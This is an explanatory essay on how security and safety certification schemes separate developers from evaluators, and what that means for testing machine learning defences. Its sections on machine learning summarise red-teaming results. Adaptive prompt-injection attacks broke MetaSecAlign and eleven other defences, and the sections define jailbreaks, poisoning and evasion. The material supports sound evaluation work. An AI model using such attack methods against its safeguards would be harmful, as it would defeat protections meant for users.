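# Evaluator independence in security and safety certification, and its lessons for testing machine learning defences

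## Who builds, who tests and who certifies

Certification is a formal statement, by someone other than a product's maker, that the product meets published requirements. Buyers of security and safety products depend on it because they can rarely check the products themselves. Common Criteria is an international standard for the security of computer products, and FIPS 140 is a US government standard for the hardware and software that perform encryption. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems that keep machinery and industrial plant from doing harm, and DO-178C is guidance that aviation authorities accept for aircraft software. All four have rules separating the people who design a product from those who judge it. Researchers who design defences for machine learning systems mostly work without such rules and test their own designs.

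MetaSecAlign is one of these defences. Its developers trained a language model to ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in the emails or files it handles for a user. They reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks with a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested the same defence in the same setting with attacks they tuned against it, and succeeded 96% of the time. They also broke eleven other defences, most of which had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers had run a kind of test that is common in their field, so the gap need not imply dishonesty. The two tests of MetaSecAlign differed both in who ran them and in how hard the testers tried, and a rule about independence directly changes only who runs the test.

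### Why buyers cannot judge for themselves

A company that buys a firewall, or a filter for its chatbot, cannot easily check the seller's claims. In daily use, a product that resists attack looks the same as one that nobody has attacked yet. Economists call it asymmetric information when one side of a trade knows more about quality than the other. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) worked out the consequences for used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car.

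In 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Anderson applied the argument to security products in *Why Information Security is Hard*. In his example, 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers have an even chance of getting either, so they offer $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, the price drops to $1,000 and the good cars stay off the market.

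The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own model, where no car sells at any price. The quality of cars, *x*, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so a sale at any price between the two would leave both better off. At a price *p* of 2 or less, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 0.75*p*, which is always less than the price. At prices above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

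Akerlof describes several institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed buyers punish the seller. Licences and diplomas certify skills that an employer or client could not easily observe. In discussing schools, Akerlof adds that the certifying institution must itself be credible, or able students gain little from its certificate. Most disputes about evaluator independence concern whether a scheme meets this condition.

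Unlike the owner of a used car, who knows its faults, the developer of a security product often does not know the product's faults. Anderson uses a stylised calculation to illustrate that different testers find different bugs. He assumes that a large program has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug in that year. A defender with ten million hours finds thousands, but has most likely missed the one that the attacker found. Anderson puts the defender's chance of having found it at 10%, but his assumptions give about 1%, which strengthens his point.

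An evaluator therefore has to uncover the faults the developer knows about and look for those the developer has missed. Honesty helps greatly in disclosing known faults. Searching for unknown ones also takes skill, time and access to the product, and an evaluator can be impartial and have none of these.

### The roles in one evaluation

Samsung's phones show how Common Criteria divides the work. On 25 February 2026 the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the government body that runs the scheme in the United States, certified "Samsung Galaxy Devices on Android 16 – Fall". The certificate runs until 25 February 2028, according to sec-certs, a public database of certification records.

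Samsung is the **developer**, the organisation that designs the product, and also the vendor, because it sells the product. The **sponsor**, usually the vendor, requests the evaluation and pays for it. Samsung's *Common Criteria smartphone certification* (2021) explains that experts, typically coordinated by a government agency, define what "secure" means for a type of product, and that anyone who wants to sell such a product can ask an independent laboratory to verify that it meets the definition. In the Norwegian scheme, for example, sec-certs lists Thinklogical as the sponsor of the evaluation of its own switch. For a product called Voice Stream Interceptor, however, sec-certs lists the sponsor as the Norwegian Defence Logistics Organization, a public body with no product to sell. The technical work of an evaluation does not require the vendor to be the sponsor.

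The **evaluator** examines and tests the product. For the Galaxy phones this was Gossamer Security Solutions, a commercial laboratory in Maryland. *Overview of ICT certification laboratories* (2018), published by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, defines an evaluation facility as an organisation that carries out evaluations independently of the products' developers. The laboratory records its verdict and reasons in an evaluation technical report, which it submits to the certifier.

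The **certifier**, here NIAP, reviews that report and issues the certificate. Common Criteria requires the certifier to be independent of the laboratory, as ENISA notes, so the developer has to satisfy both. NIAP's public document on an earlier version of the phones, *Samsung Galaxy Devices on Android 14* (2024), lists three people from Gossamer as the testing laboratory and a separate validation team of three from The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

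A certifier vouches for less than buyers may suppose. On the Android 16 certificate, NIAP (2026) confirms that the laboratory's conclusions are "consistent with the evidence adduced". This is a judgement on the laboratory's reasoning and does not mean that NIAP attacked the phones itself. NIAP also limits the certificate to one version of the product in one configuration, declines to endorse the product, and gives no warranty. In Akerlof's terms, the buyer gets a certification without a guarantee, because NIAP has not promised to bear the loss if the evaluation missed something.

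An **accreditation body** checks the laboratory itself, formally confirming that it is impartial and generally competent, usually against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. In the United States, a programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this. Accreditation is weak evidence that a laboratory can find flaws in a smartphone, for example, so schemes add a step that ENISA calls licensing, in which the certifier assesses whether the laboratory has the technical skill for a given field. The certifier may later observe evaluations in progress or review completed ones. Accreditation bodies also have overseers. Each EU country has exactly one national accreditation body, and these bodies assess one another.

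The last party is the **relying party**, the person or organisation that will suffer if the product fails. For the Galaxy phones this might be a government department that issues them to its staff. It normally chooses neither the laboratory nor the certifier, and it may be in a different country. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, governments accept one another's certificates so that nobody has to evaluate a product again. Seventeen countries carried out evaluations in 2015, and nine more accepted the results.

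The sponsor, whose phone is being evaluated, chooses and pays the laboratory. The certifier reviews the laboratory's work, and the accreditation body audits its procedures. Only the laboratory routinely tests the phone, and being paid by the sponsor gives it a conflict of interest. The certifier and the accreditation body exist partly to limit that conflict.

### From government evaluators to commercial laboratories

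In the first large scheme, the relying party did the testing and the vendor did not pay for it. The US Department of Defense set up a computer security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981 (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). In August 1983 the centre published its evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book. NCSC's *Trusted Product Evaluations*, the centre's guide, traces the centre's task of maintaining those criteria to a Defense Department directive of October 1982. Teams from the government and from government-funded research centres examined commercial products and graded them from class D, for minimal protection, up to A1, for a verified design. The NSA did this as the agency responsible for protecting classified information, and Murdoch's *How Certification Systems Fail* contrasts it with the commercial laboratories that test products under FIPS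 140 and Common Criteria.

Such evaluators could give vendors unwelcome results. A draft of the criteria had listed RACF, IBM's mainframe security software, as an example of a candidate for class C2, but in 1984 the evaluators put it in C1, one class lower. According to Lipner, vendors found the centre's interpretations of its rules opaque and one-sided.

The NSA's scheme was open only to American vendors. Other countries set up rival schemes, many of them under a European set of criteria called ITSEC, and a vendor that wanted to sell in both the United States and Europe needed two evaluations. Common Criteria replaced both sets of rules in 1999 but kept ITSEC's payment arrangement, in which the vendor, and no longer the government, paid a commercial firm for the evaluation. Anderson blames this arrangement for giving vendors a motive to look for the most lenient evaluator. Britain licensed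 its commercial laboratories in the hope that the threat of losing the licence would keep them strict. The NSA and NIST had also started to move American evaluations at the lower grades to accredited commercial laboratories.

After the change, one evaluation could serve many national markets, and foreign vendors could get their products evaluated. But the relying party lost direct control over the testers.

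### Attacks on machine learning, and how to count them

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of from rules a programmer wrote. A machine learning defence is a method meant to keep such a model working as intended when someone manipulates its inputs or training data. NIST maintains a standard vocabulary for these attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

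In an **evasion** attack, the attacker alters an input to make a finished model get it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs this way. In **data poisoning**, the attacker controls part of the training data, so the damage is done before anyone tests the finished model, and an evaluator who receives only that model may be unable to inspect the cause.

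An application designer typically joins trusted instructions to text from a less trusted source and gives a language model both together. In a **prompt injection**, the attacker puts their own instructions into the untrusted text. The injection is direct if the attacker is the user who types that text, and indirect if the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a web page. A **jailbreak** is an attempt by the user to get past restrictions on what the model will produce. Nasr and colleagues call an attack a jailbreak when the user works against the model's designer and a prompt injection when an outsider works against the user, so their use of "prompt injection" covers roughly what NIST calls the indirect kind.

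Any of these attacks can be static or adaptive. The tester chooses a **static attack** before seeing the defence, often from a published list. The tester designs an **adaptive attack** with knowledge of the defence and revises it until it works or the tester gives up. Nasr and colleagues tried both on two simple defences that change only the wording and layout of the text a model receives. The static attacks that come with AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the researchers' own adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The same outsiders ran both tests, so independence cannot account for the difference, and a wholly independent laboratory that used only the published list would have passed both defences.

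The figures are **attack success rates**, which measure the share of attempts, or of targeted cases, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. A rate means little unless we know its conditions, such as what counts as success, how much the attacker may know about the defence and how many tries the attacker gets. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the people succeeded in every one and an automated search succeeded in 69%. But a scenario counted as broken by people once any participant had broken it, so the human figure does not measure how often a single person would succeed. A low rate is also harder to interpret than a high one. Successful attacks show that the defence is weak against them, but failed attacks may mean either that the defence is strong or that the tester gave up early.

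Outside testing of this sort usually comes after publication, if it comes at all. Vassilev and colleagues advise researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They concede that this is hard and slow, so evaluations of new defences are often less rigorous and make the defences look stronger than they turn out to be. In certification terms, researchers who test their own defence are both developer and evaluator. They choose the attacks and decide when to stop, and no certifier reviews that decision. A company that adopts the defence because of its published rate is the relying party.

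## What it means for an evaluator to be independent

A researcher who wants someone else to test a defence could ask a colleague, hire a laboratory or wait for a competitor to attack it. Each is separate from the developer in a different way, and the differences affect which faults they find and whether anyone hears about those faults. Software engineers have had terms for these differences for decades, because buyers of military and space software often pay a second team to check the first team's work.

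Engineers call that work independent verification and validation, or IV&V. Verification checks that software matches its specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, covers both in its standard 1012. The definitions below come from the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005). The current edition is IEEE (2025).

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

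**Technical independence** means that the evaluators took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. This matters because people close to a design overlook subtle errors in it. Evaluators should also use or build their own tools. They may share tools that would cost too much to duplicate, such as compilers and simulators, but they have to test these first in case an error in the tool hides an error in the software.

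**Managerial independence** means the evaluators belong to an organisation outside both the development group and the project's management. They decide which parts to test, how and when, and they report their findings to the project's managers without asking the developers for approval.

**Financial independence** means that someone outside the development organisation controls the evaluators' budget. Otherwise a developer who is running late can take money from the evaluators to fix other problems, or use the budget to put pressure on them.

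A team can have one kind of independence and lack another. In the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a committee that reviewed the Space Shuttle's software describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The office had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme. But the Shuttle programme partly funded its work, so it lacked financial independence. The US Navy separated the roles more fully for its Trident submarines, where one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it.

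IEEE grades five common arrangements by how independent the evaluators are. "Classical" evaluators have full technical, managerial and financial independence, which regulators generally require where a failure could kill people. In the "modified" arrangement, one lead contractor manages the whole project and hires both the developers and the evaluators, which weakens managerial independence. "Integrated" evaluators have their own managers and budget but work beside the developers and attend their reviews, so they give up some technical independence for faster feedback. "Internal" evaluators work for the developer's own company, and their independence of each kind is only conditional. "Embedded" evaluators work alongside the development team, mostly checking that it follows procedure, and have almost no independence.

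IEEE treats evaluators in the modified form as financially independent because they have a separate budget, but the National Academies point out that these evaluators still get their funding and direction from the same organisation as the developers. The same disagreement arises whenever a vendor pays an outside laboratory a fixed fee.

Separation also has a drawback. The US Air Force told the Shuttle committee that the further evaluators are from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings take to reach the people who can use them.

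### Who appoints the evaluator and who publishes the result

IEEE's definitions suit a large customer that hires the evaluators and reads their reports. In product certification, the vendor usually hires the evaluators, and most buyers see only what someone chooses to publish. So it also matters who controls the hiring and who controls what is published.

One part of independence is control over appointment, meaning who picks the evaluator and who can replace it. A laboratory may have its own staff, its own managers and a budget that nobody can cut, but its staff may still know that the vendor will decide which laboratory evaluates the next product.

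The other is control over publication. Under IEEE's rules, the evaluators' findings must reach the project's managers, but none of the three definitions requires anyone to make them public. If the developer can keep failures private, buyers see only the passes and cannot tell how many evaluations failed.

### Impartiality, competence and "third party"

Independence describes an evaluator's relationships, which an outsider can check from contracts and organisation charts. Impartiality concerns how the evaluator judges. ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory accreditation standard, defines impartiality as objectivity, meaning that a laboratory has no conflicts of interest or has resolved them so that they do not affect its work. A laboratory can meet this definition even if the vendor pays it or the manufacturer owns it. Independence makes impartiality easier to believe, but an evaluator can have either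 without the other.

Competence is separate from independence, and the two can conflict because the people who know most about a new system are often those who built it. IEEE gives familiarity with the system as the main benefit of internal evaluators, and the National Academies want outside evaluators to know the system already or have the background to learn it quickly.

Standards bodies also sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the supplier checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, a buyer or user checks it, as under the Orange Book. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. The label "third party" does not indicate who chose or paid the assessor, or how thoroughly the assessor examined the product.

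### Four hard cases

The table applies the five kinds of control to evaluators who are hard to classify.

| Evaluator | Technical independence | Managerial independence | Financial independence | Who appoints | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague in the next team | Partial | Partial | Weak | Developer | Developer |
| Outside laboratory paid by the vendor | Strong | Depends on the scheme | Disputed | Vendor | Depends on the scheme |
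| Rival researcher | Strong | Strong | Strong | The rival | The rival |
| Outsider who reuses the author's test code | Weak | Strong | Strong | The outsider | The outsider |

A colleague who evaluates a developer's work sees it afresh but shares the developer's employer, tools and habits of thought. IEEE and the National Academies warn that pressure from peers can make such an evaluator test less aggressively or report late. Evaluation by a colleague is still better than having developers judge their own work. IEC 61508 accepts a separate person or department for some systems and requires a separate organisation for others.

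A laboratory paid by the vendor has its own staff and methods. If its fee is fixed and due whatever the verdict, the vendor cannot cut off funding partway through the evaluation, so the laboratory seems nearly to meet IEEE's financial test. But IEEE's definition covers only the budget for the current evaluation, and the laboratory may also want future work from the vendor.

The rival researcher passes every test of independence but is plainly not impartial, since breaking a well-known defence earns a publication. This bias does little harm when an attack succeeds, because others can run the attack themselves and need not trust the person who found it. They should still check that the attack stays within the conditions the developer claimed to cover. But rivals have little reason to publish failed attacks, so when no attack on a defence is published, readers cannot tell whether many people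 tried and failed or nobody tried.

An outsider who reuses the author's test code has no ties to the author but is as limited as a laboratory that runs only a published list of attacks. Rerunning the code can still catch an arithmetic slip or a false report. IEEE's rule on shared tools suggests a partial remedy, which is to run the code first on a defence already known to be weak. If the code rates that defence as strong, its result on the new one is weak evidence.

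### Does a separate team find more faults?

NASA's Langley Research Center funded a study of independent verification and validation (IV&V). According to a technical report on the study, *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), two groups built software from the same requirements, and only one of them had an IV&V team. The researchers recorded when each group detected its faults and how long it took to remove them. Arthur, Gröner and colleagues (1999) published the results in *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation*.

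According to the summary in *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000), the group with the independent verification and validation (IV&V) team detected errors a full phase earlier in development (for example, during design instead of coding) and needed half the effort to remove them. Its finished program also did substantially better in a test of correct operation.

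The study's main weakness is that it compared only two groups, and one may have had better programmers. Arthur and colleagues did report statistical tests, but these can't rule out that explanation, because all the faults came from the same two groups. *Report on Quasi-Experiment for Evaluating SEES* (1995), a Virginia Tech report that appears to describe the same work, calls it a quasi-experiment and treats it as preparation for a more costly "true experiment". The IV&V team probably also added to the number of people looking for faults, so some of the benefit may come from extra labour rather than separation. Arthur is also an advocate of IV&V, as the subtitle of his paper with Nance, "A Recipe for Failure", shows.

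Evidence from working projects on the value of independent verification and validation (IV&V) is mixed. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried IV&V on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects, compared them with two similar earlier projects, and found that IV&V improved neither the process nor the product (*A practical experience with independent verification and validation*). The comparison is weak because it covers only four projects and the two without IV&V came first. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) analysed several releases of the Space Shuttle's flight software and concluded that IV&V was valuable, but they had no second Shuttle programme without IV&V for comparison.

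The savings from independent verification and validation (IV&V) seem to depend heavily on when it starts. Arthur and Nance cite a 1981 study by Radatz, which estimated that IV&V recovers 92% to 180% of its cost if it starts when developers are writing the requirements, but only 20% to 28% if it starts at the coding stage. Outside tests of published machine learning defences come too late for these savings, though they can still correct a false claim of robustness. None of these studies measured how well separate evaluators do that.

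Together, the studies provide modest evidence that a separate team helps, but no reliable estimate of how much.

### Separate people who make the same mistakes

A second team adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Engineers once relied on this idea to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) dates the technique to 1978. If each of two programs fails on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

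Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports an experiment on whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

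The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. To see how often they should have failed together, let *p*₁ to *p*₂₇ be their individual failure rates. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇),

and the chance that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)].

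The chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. At the measured failure rates, this predicts about 126 such inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times the prediction and about 100 standard deviations above it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. Several students had made the same geometry mistake when checking whether three points lie on a line. They tested whether the angle between the points was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs.

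Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the experiment used classroom programmers following a casual process, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also cited a NASA study that one of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on. It examined 20 programs from four universities and again found that failures were not independent.

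Knight and Leveson themselves noted other limits. They used a single problem, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. They also did not conclude that separate versions are useless, since the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and a majority vote of three failed on only 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.0001%. The question is practical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and The Shape of Code reports that people have started to experiment with them.

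The experiment studied people who write programs, but Knight and Leveson give some support for applying its result to people who test them. They cite a study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They attribute this to test writers being prone to the same errors as programmers. By the same reasoning, two laboratories whose staff learned from the same papers and use the same published attacks may miss the same weakness in a defence.

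### How much a pass should change a buyer's mind

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the quality of the test matters so much. Suppose 10% of new defences are sound and 90% are weak. The authors' own tests pass every sound defence and 95% of the weak ones. An outside test passes 95% of the sound defences, because testers sometimes err, and 20% of the weak ones.

Of 1,000 defences, 100 are sound and 900 are weak. The authors' tests pass all 100 sound defences and 855 weak ones, so a defence that passes has a 100/955, or about 10.5%, chance of being sound. A buyer learns almost nothing from that pass, because the chance was already 10% before the test. The outside test passes 95 sound defences and 180 weak ones, so a pass raises the chance to 95/275, or about 35%, although most defences that pass are still weak. The 35% figure also assumes that buyers hear about every test.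 If a vendor tries several laboratories and shows only a pass, the chance is lower.

A failure in the outside test is much more informative. Five sound defences and 720 weak ones fail, so a failed defence has less than a 1% chance of being sound.

This calculation depends on how many weak defences pass, not on who tests them. An honest outsider who only reruns the authors' code also passes 95% of the weak defences, so the buyer's confidence in a defence that passes stays at 10.5%. If the authors attacked their own defence as hard as a determined outsider would, that confidence would rise to the full 35%, provided the buyer could tell how hard they had tried.

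A second outside test can add a lot of evidence or none. If it catches weak defences independently of the first, then 90 sound ones and 36 weak ones pass both, and the chance that a defence is sound rises to about 71%. If the second laboratory uses the same attacks and passes everything the first one passed, the chance stays at 35%. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the chance usually falls between these two figures. For example, if 60% of the weak defences that survived the first test also survive the second, the chance after two passes is about 46%.

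## Independence graded by possible harm in IEC 61508 and DO-178C

Independent checking costs money and slows projects down, so safety engineers do not apply it equally to every product. IEC 61508 and DO-178C both require more separation between builders and checkers as the possible harm from a failure grows. Under IEC 61508, the assessor may be a colleague when the possible harm is low but must come from another organisation when it is highest. DO-178C instead increases the number of checks that someone other than the author must do, and that person can be close to the project at every level.

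### Person, department and organisation

In IEC 61508, a controller that closes a valve when tank pressure gets too high performs a safety function. Each such function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only occasionally, SIL 1 means it fails less than one time in ten, and SIL 4 means less than one time in 10,000.

Before the hazard is present, one or more assessors must judge whether the system is safe enough, a step called a functional safety assessment. IEC (1997), the International Electrotechnical Commission's draft of the first edition, gives the assessors access to everyone who worked on the system and to all relevant documents and equipment. They then recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry group, assessors must also consider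 whether the requirements are complete and sufficient. The group adds that specification errors caused almost half of serious incidents.

The draft's volume of definitions, IEC (1997), defines three degrees of independence. An **independent person** takes no part in the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. An **independent department** is separate from the departments responsible for those activities. An **independent organisation** is separate, in management and other resources, from the organisations responsible for those activities.

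All three definitions refer only to the phase of work under assessment. An engineer who helped write the hazard analysis could therefore count as independent when assessing the software, but may be slow to notice that the software follows a mistaken analysis. Only the definition of an independent organisation mentions management and resources, so only it comes close to managerial and financial independence as IEEE defines them. None of the three covers who appoints the assessor or who may read the report.

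### How the minimum rises

The draft sets the minimum in two tables. One applies while engineers design and build the electronics and software, and it goes by SIL. The other applies to most of the rest of the system's life, from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning, and it goes by the harm a failure could do. The two tables have the same pattern:

| Consequence of failure | SIL | Usual minimum | Minimum for new or complex designs |
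|---|---|---|---|
| A: minor injury | 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| B: serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| C: several deaths | 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| D: very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

Consequence and SIL share a row here only because they require the same minimum level of independence. A system whose failure could kill several people does not automatically need SIL 3, since the SIL also depends on how often the danger arises and what other protection exists. If a system has several safety functions, the highest SIL among them determines the minimum. One SIL 3 function among twenty SIL 1 functions requires at least an independent department.

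The table cells in the 2010 edition are marked X, X1, X2 or Y. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by the industrial control system maker Yokogawa, explains that X marks the minimum level of independence and Y marks a level that is insufficient. X1 and X2 are alternatives, only one of which applies to a given project. At SIL 3, X1 stands beside the independent department and X2 beside the independent organisation. A department is enough if X1 applies, and X2 then imposes no requirement. If X2 applies, the project needs an independent organisation, and X1 is read as Y. The 1997 draft contains the same rule but uses HR, for "highly recommended", and NR, for "not recommended".

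X2 is more likely to apply when the company has little experience with similar designs, the design or technology is novel, the system is complex, or its features are not standardised. A firm building its tenth burner controller on a familiar pattern might justify X1, but a firm building its first on a new processor probably could not. Yokogawa calls the stricter option preferable at SIL 2 and SIL 3, but the draft is firmer, making the weaker option insufficient once X2 applies.

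The project's own managers have some influence over how independent the assessors are. If no standard for their industry settles the choice between X1 and X2, the project must choose and give its reasons. The assessment plan states the level of independence, and both the assessors and the managers responsible for safety must approve the plan. The draft let a project go below the minimum level of independence if it explained why in writing.

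### An independent organisation inside the same company

A note in IEC's draft allows a company's own staff to serve as the "independent organisation". They must be skilled in risk assessment and in safety systems, and their unit must have management and resources separate from those of the main development group. Under the same note, a small company with nobody sufficiently separate from the project must go outside even for an "independent person". Omron, another maker of industrial controls, repeats the note in a help page, *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, for customers who wonder whether they need third-party certification.

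US government researchers adapted the scheme for mining machinery and made the same allowance. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) replaces "independent organisation" with "third party", but defines that term to include a division or subsidiary with separate management and resources. A buyer who reads that a third party assessed a machine could easily miss this. The adapted scheme is stricter in that it highly recommends annual follow-up assessments at SIL 2 and SIL 3, with the same degree of independence as the first, so that the developer cannot change the product unobserved after it passes.

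In practice, outsiders often do the work anyway. Lundteigen's university course chapter *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* describes a typical assessment as a few days of preparation for one or two people, followed by one or two days of visits and interviews. The assessors spot-check the main documents. This is a small effort compared with the months or years of work under review. The tables set no minimum for effort, and an outside organisation that spends three days on a system may find less than a well-informed department that spends three weeks.

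Companies also misread the rules. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) describes firms that keep an arrangement suited to SIL 2 for a SIL 3 project and discover the problem late, when the assessors are already working inside the delivery team. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it benefits from this concern, but its description is consistent with the standard's tables.

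Assessors also have to get along with developers, and advisers disagree about how accommodating assessors should be. The 61508 Association describes assessment as a collaborative effort and suggests that an assessor who meets a defensive team may need to be less critical and more helpful. Nunns, in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, an article from the engineering company ABB, warns that assessors can get drawn into arguments about a project's costs and deadlines. He proposes a written code of conduct under which assessors give advice only if it cannot compromise their independence. A softer tone may well get more information out of a team, but an assessor who also softens the findings defeats the purpose of independence.

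### Looser and stricter versions in other industries

IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508 for the process industries, such as chemicals and oil. Nunns calls its approach to independence more relaxed, because the requirement does not rise with the SIL or the consequences of failure. The assessment team needs at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. The 61508 Association adds that whoever plans an assessment must consider how independent the team should be. An assessor for a chemical plant's SIL 3 shutdown system might therefore be independent enough under IEC 61511 but too close to the project under IEC 61508. Nunns advises companies to decide at the start which standard to follow.

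Carmakers use ISO 26262, which has its own risk scale, from ASIL A to ASIL D, and four grades of independence:

- **I0**: a review is advisable, and if it takes place, someone other than the author must do it.
- **I1**: someone other than the author must do the review.
- **I2**: the reviewer must come from a different team, with a different immediate boss.
- **I3**: the reviewer must come from a department or organisation with separate management, resources and authority to release the product.

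The independence grades in ISO 26262 are more precise than those in IEC 61508. An outsider can check on an organisation chart whether the assessor and the developer have different immediate bosses. Control over release matters because a manager with a launch date has a reason to want a pass. For the overall safety assessment, the grade rises from I0 at ASIL B to I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D.

The review of the hazard analysis is an exception, because it needs I3 whatever the risk level. The hazard analysis determines the ASIL, which in turn sets how much independence every later review needs. If developers could rate their own product as low-risk without a strict outside check, they could also avoid strict checks afterwards. Every scheme that grades independence by harm has this weakness, since somebody must first estimate the harm.

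A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting and still classes the document as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The voting draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), contains a new binding annex with separate tables of minimum independence for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. The 1997 draft left independence in verification to each industry's standards. The new edition therefore requires minimum independence for the routine checks that a project makes throughout development, as well as for the assessor's occasional judgement.

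### "With independence" in DO-178C

Holloway notes in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that compliance with DO-178B, the previous version of DO-178C, was the main route to approval for airliner software for about two decades. DO-178C followed in December 2011 and consists largely of objectives that a developer must meet, such as showing that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The developer must meet some of these objectives "with independence".

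For verification, this independence requires only that someone other than the item's author checks it. The checker can report to the same manager as the author. A software tool can replace the second person if the developer has first qualified it by producing evidence that it does the check reliably. When engineers test code against its detailed requirements, the person who writes the test cases must not have written the code. The rule is stronger for quality assurance, which checks whether the team followed its own plans and standards, because its staff must also have the authority to get problems corrected.

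The software level depends on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. The objective tables in DO-178C give these totals:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Of these, verification | Of these, quality assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

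Level E software, whose failure has no effect on safety, has no objectives. Some published counts give 33 objectives requiring independence at Level A instead of 30. The higher count may include DO-178C's three objectives for dealing with the certification authority, but this is only a guess. The five quality assurance objectives do not explain the difference, because the total of 30 already includes them.

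DO-178C lets developers verify all of their own work at Level C, where a failure is classed as "major" and can injure people on board. IEC 61508 requires at least an independent person even at SIL 1. The comparison is not quite fair, because the aviation authority or its delegates also review the developer's evidence, but within the project DO-178C is clearly more permissive.

To illustrate what changes from level to level, suppose a program permits reverse thrust if there is weight on the wheels and either the wheels are spinning fast or the radio altimeter reads close to zero. Developers must measure how thoroughly their tests exercise this rule.

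- At **Level D**, they do not have to measure this at all. They test the program only against its high-level requirements.
- At **Level C**, the tests must run every statement in the code. One test in which the program permits reverse thrust is enough for this rule, and the author may confirm the result.
- At **Level B**, the tests must also make the decision come out both ways, which takes two tests. Someone other than the author must confirm the result.
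- At **Level A**, the tests must also demonstrate that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Again, someone else must confirm it.

Four tests are enough at Level A. In the first, there is weight on the wheels, the wheels are spinning fast and the altimeter reads high, so the program permits reverse thrust. The second removes only the weight, and the program blocks reverse thrust. The third restores the weight but stops the wheels, and the program blocks it again. The fourth keeps the weight on and the wheels stopped, but the altimeter reads close to zero, and the program permits reverse thrust.

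From Level C to Level B of DO-178C, the test becomes harder and a second person has to confirm it. Because both changes happen at once, we cannot use the safety record of aircraft software to determine how much of the benefit is due to the second person.

### Correct software and safe software

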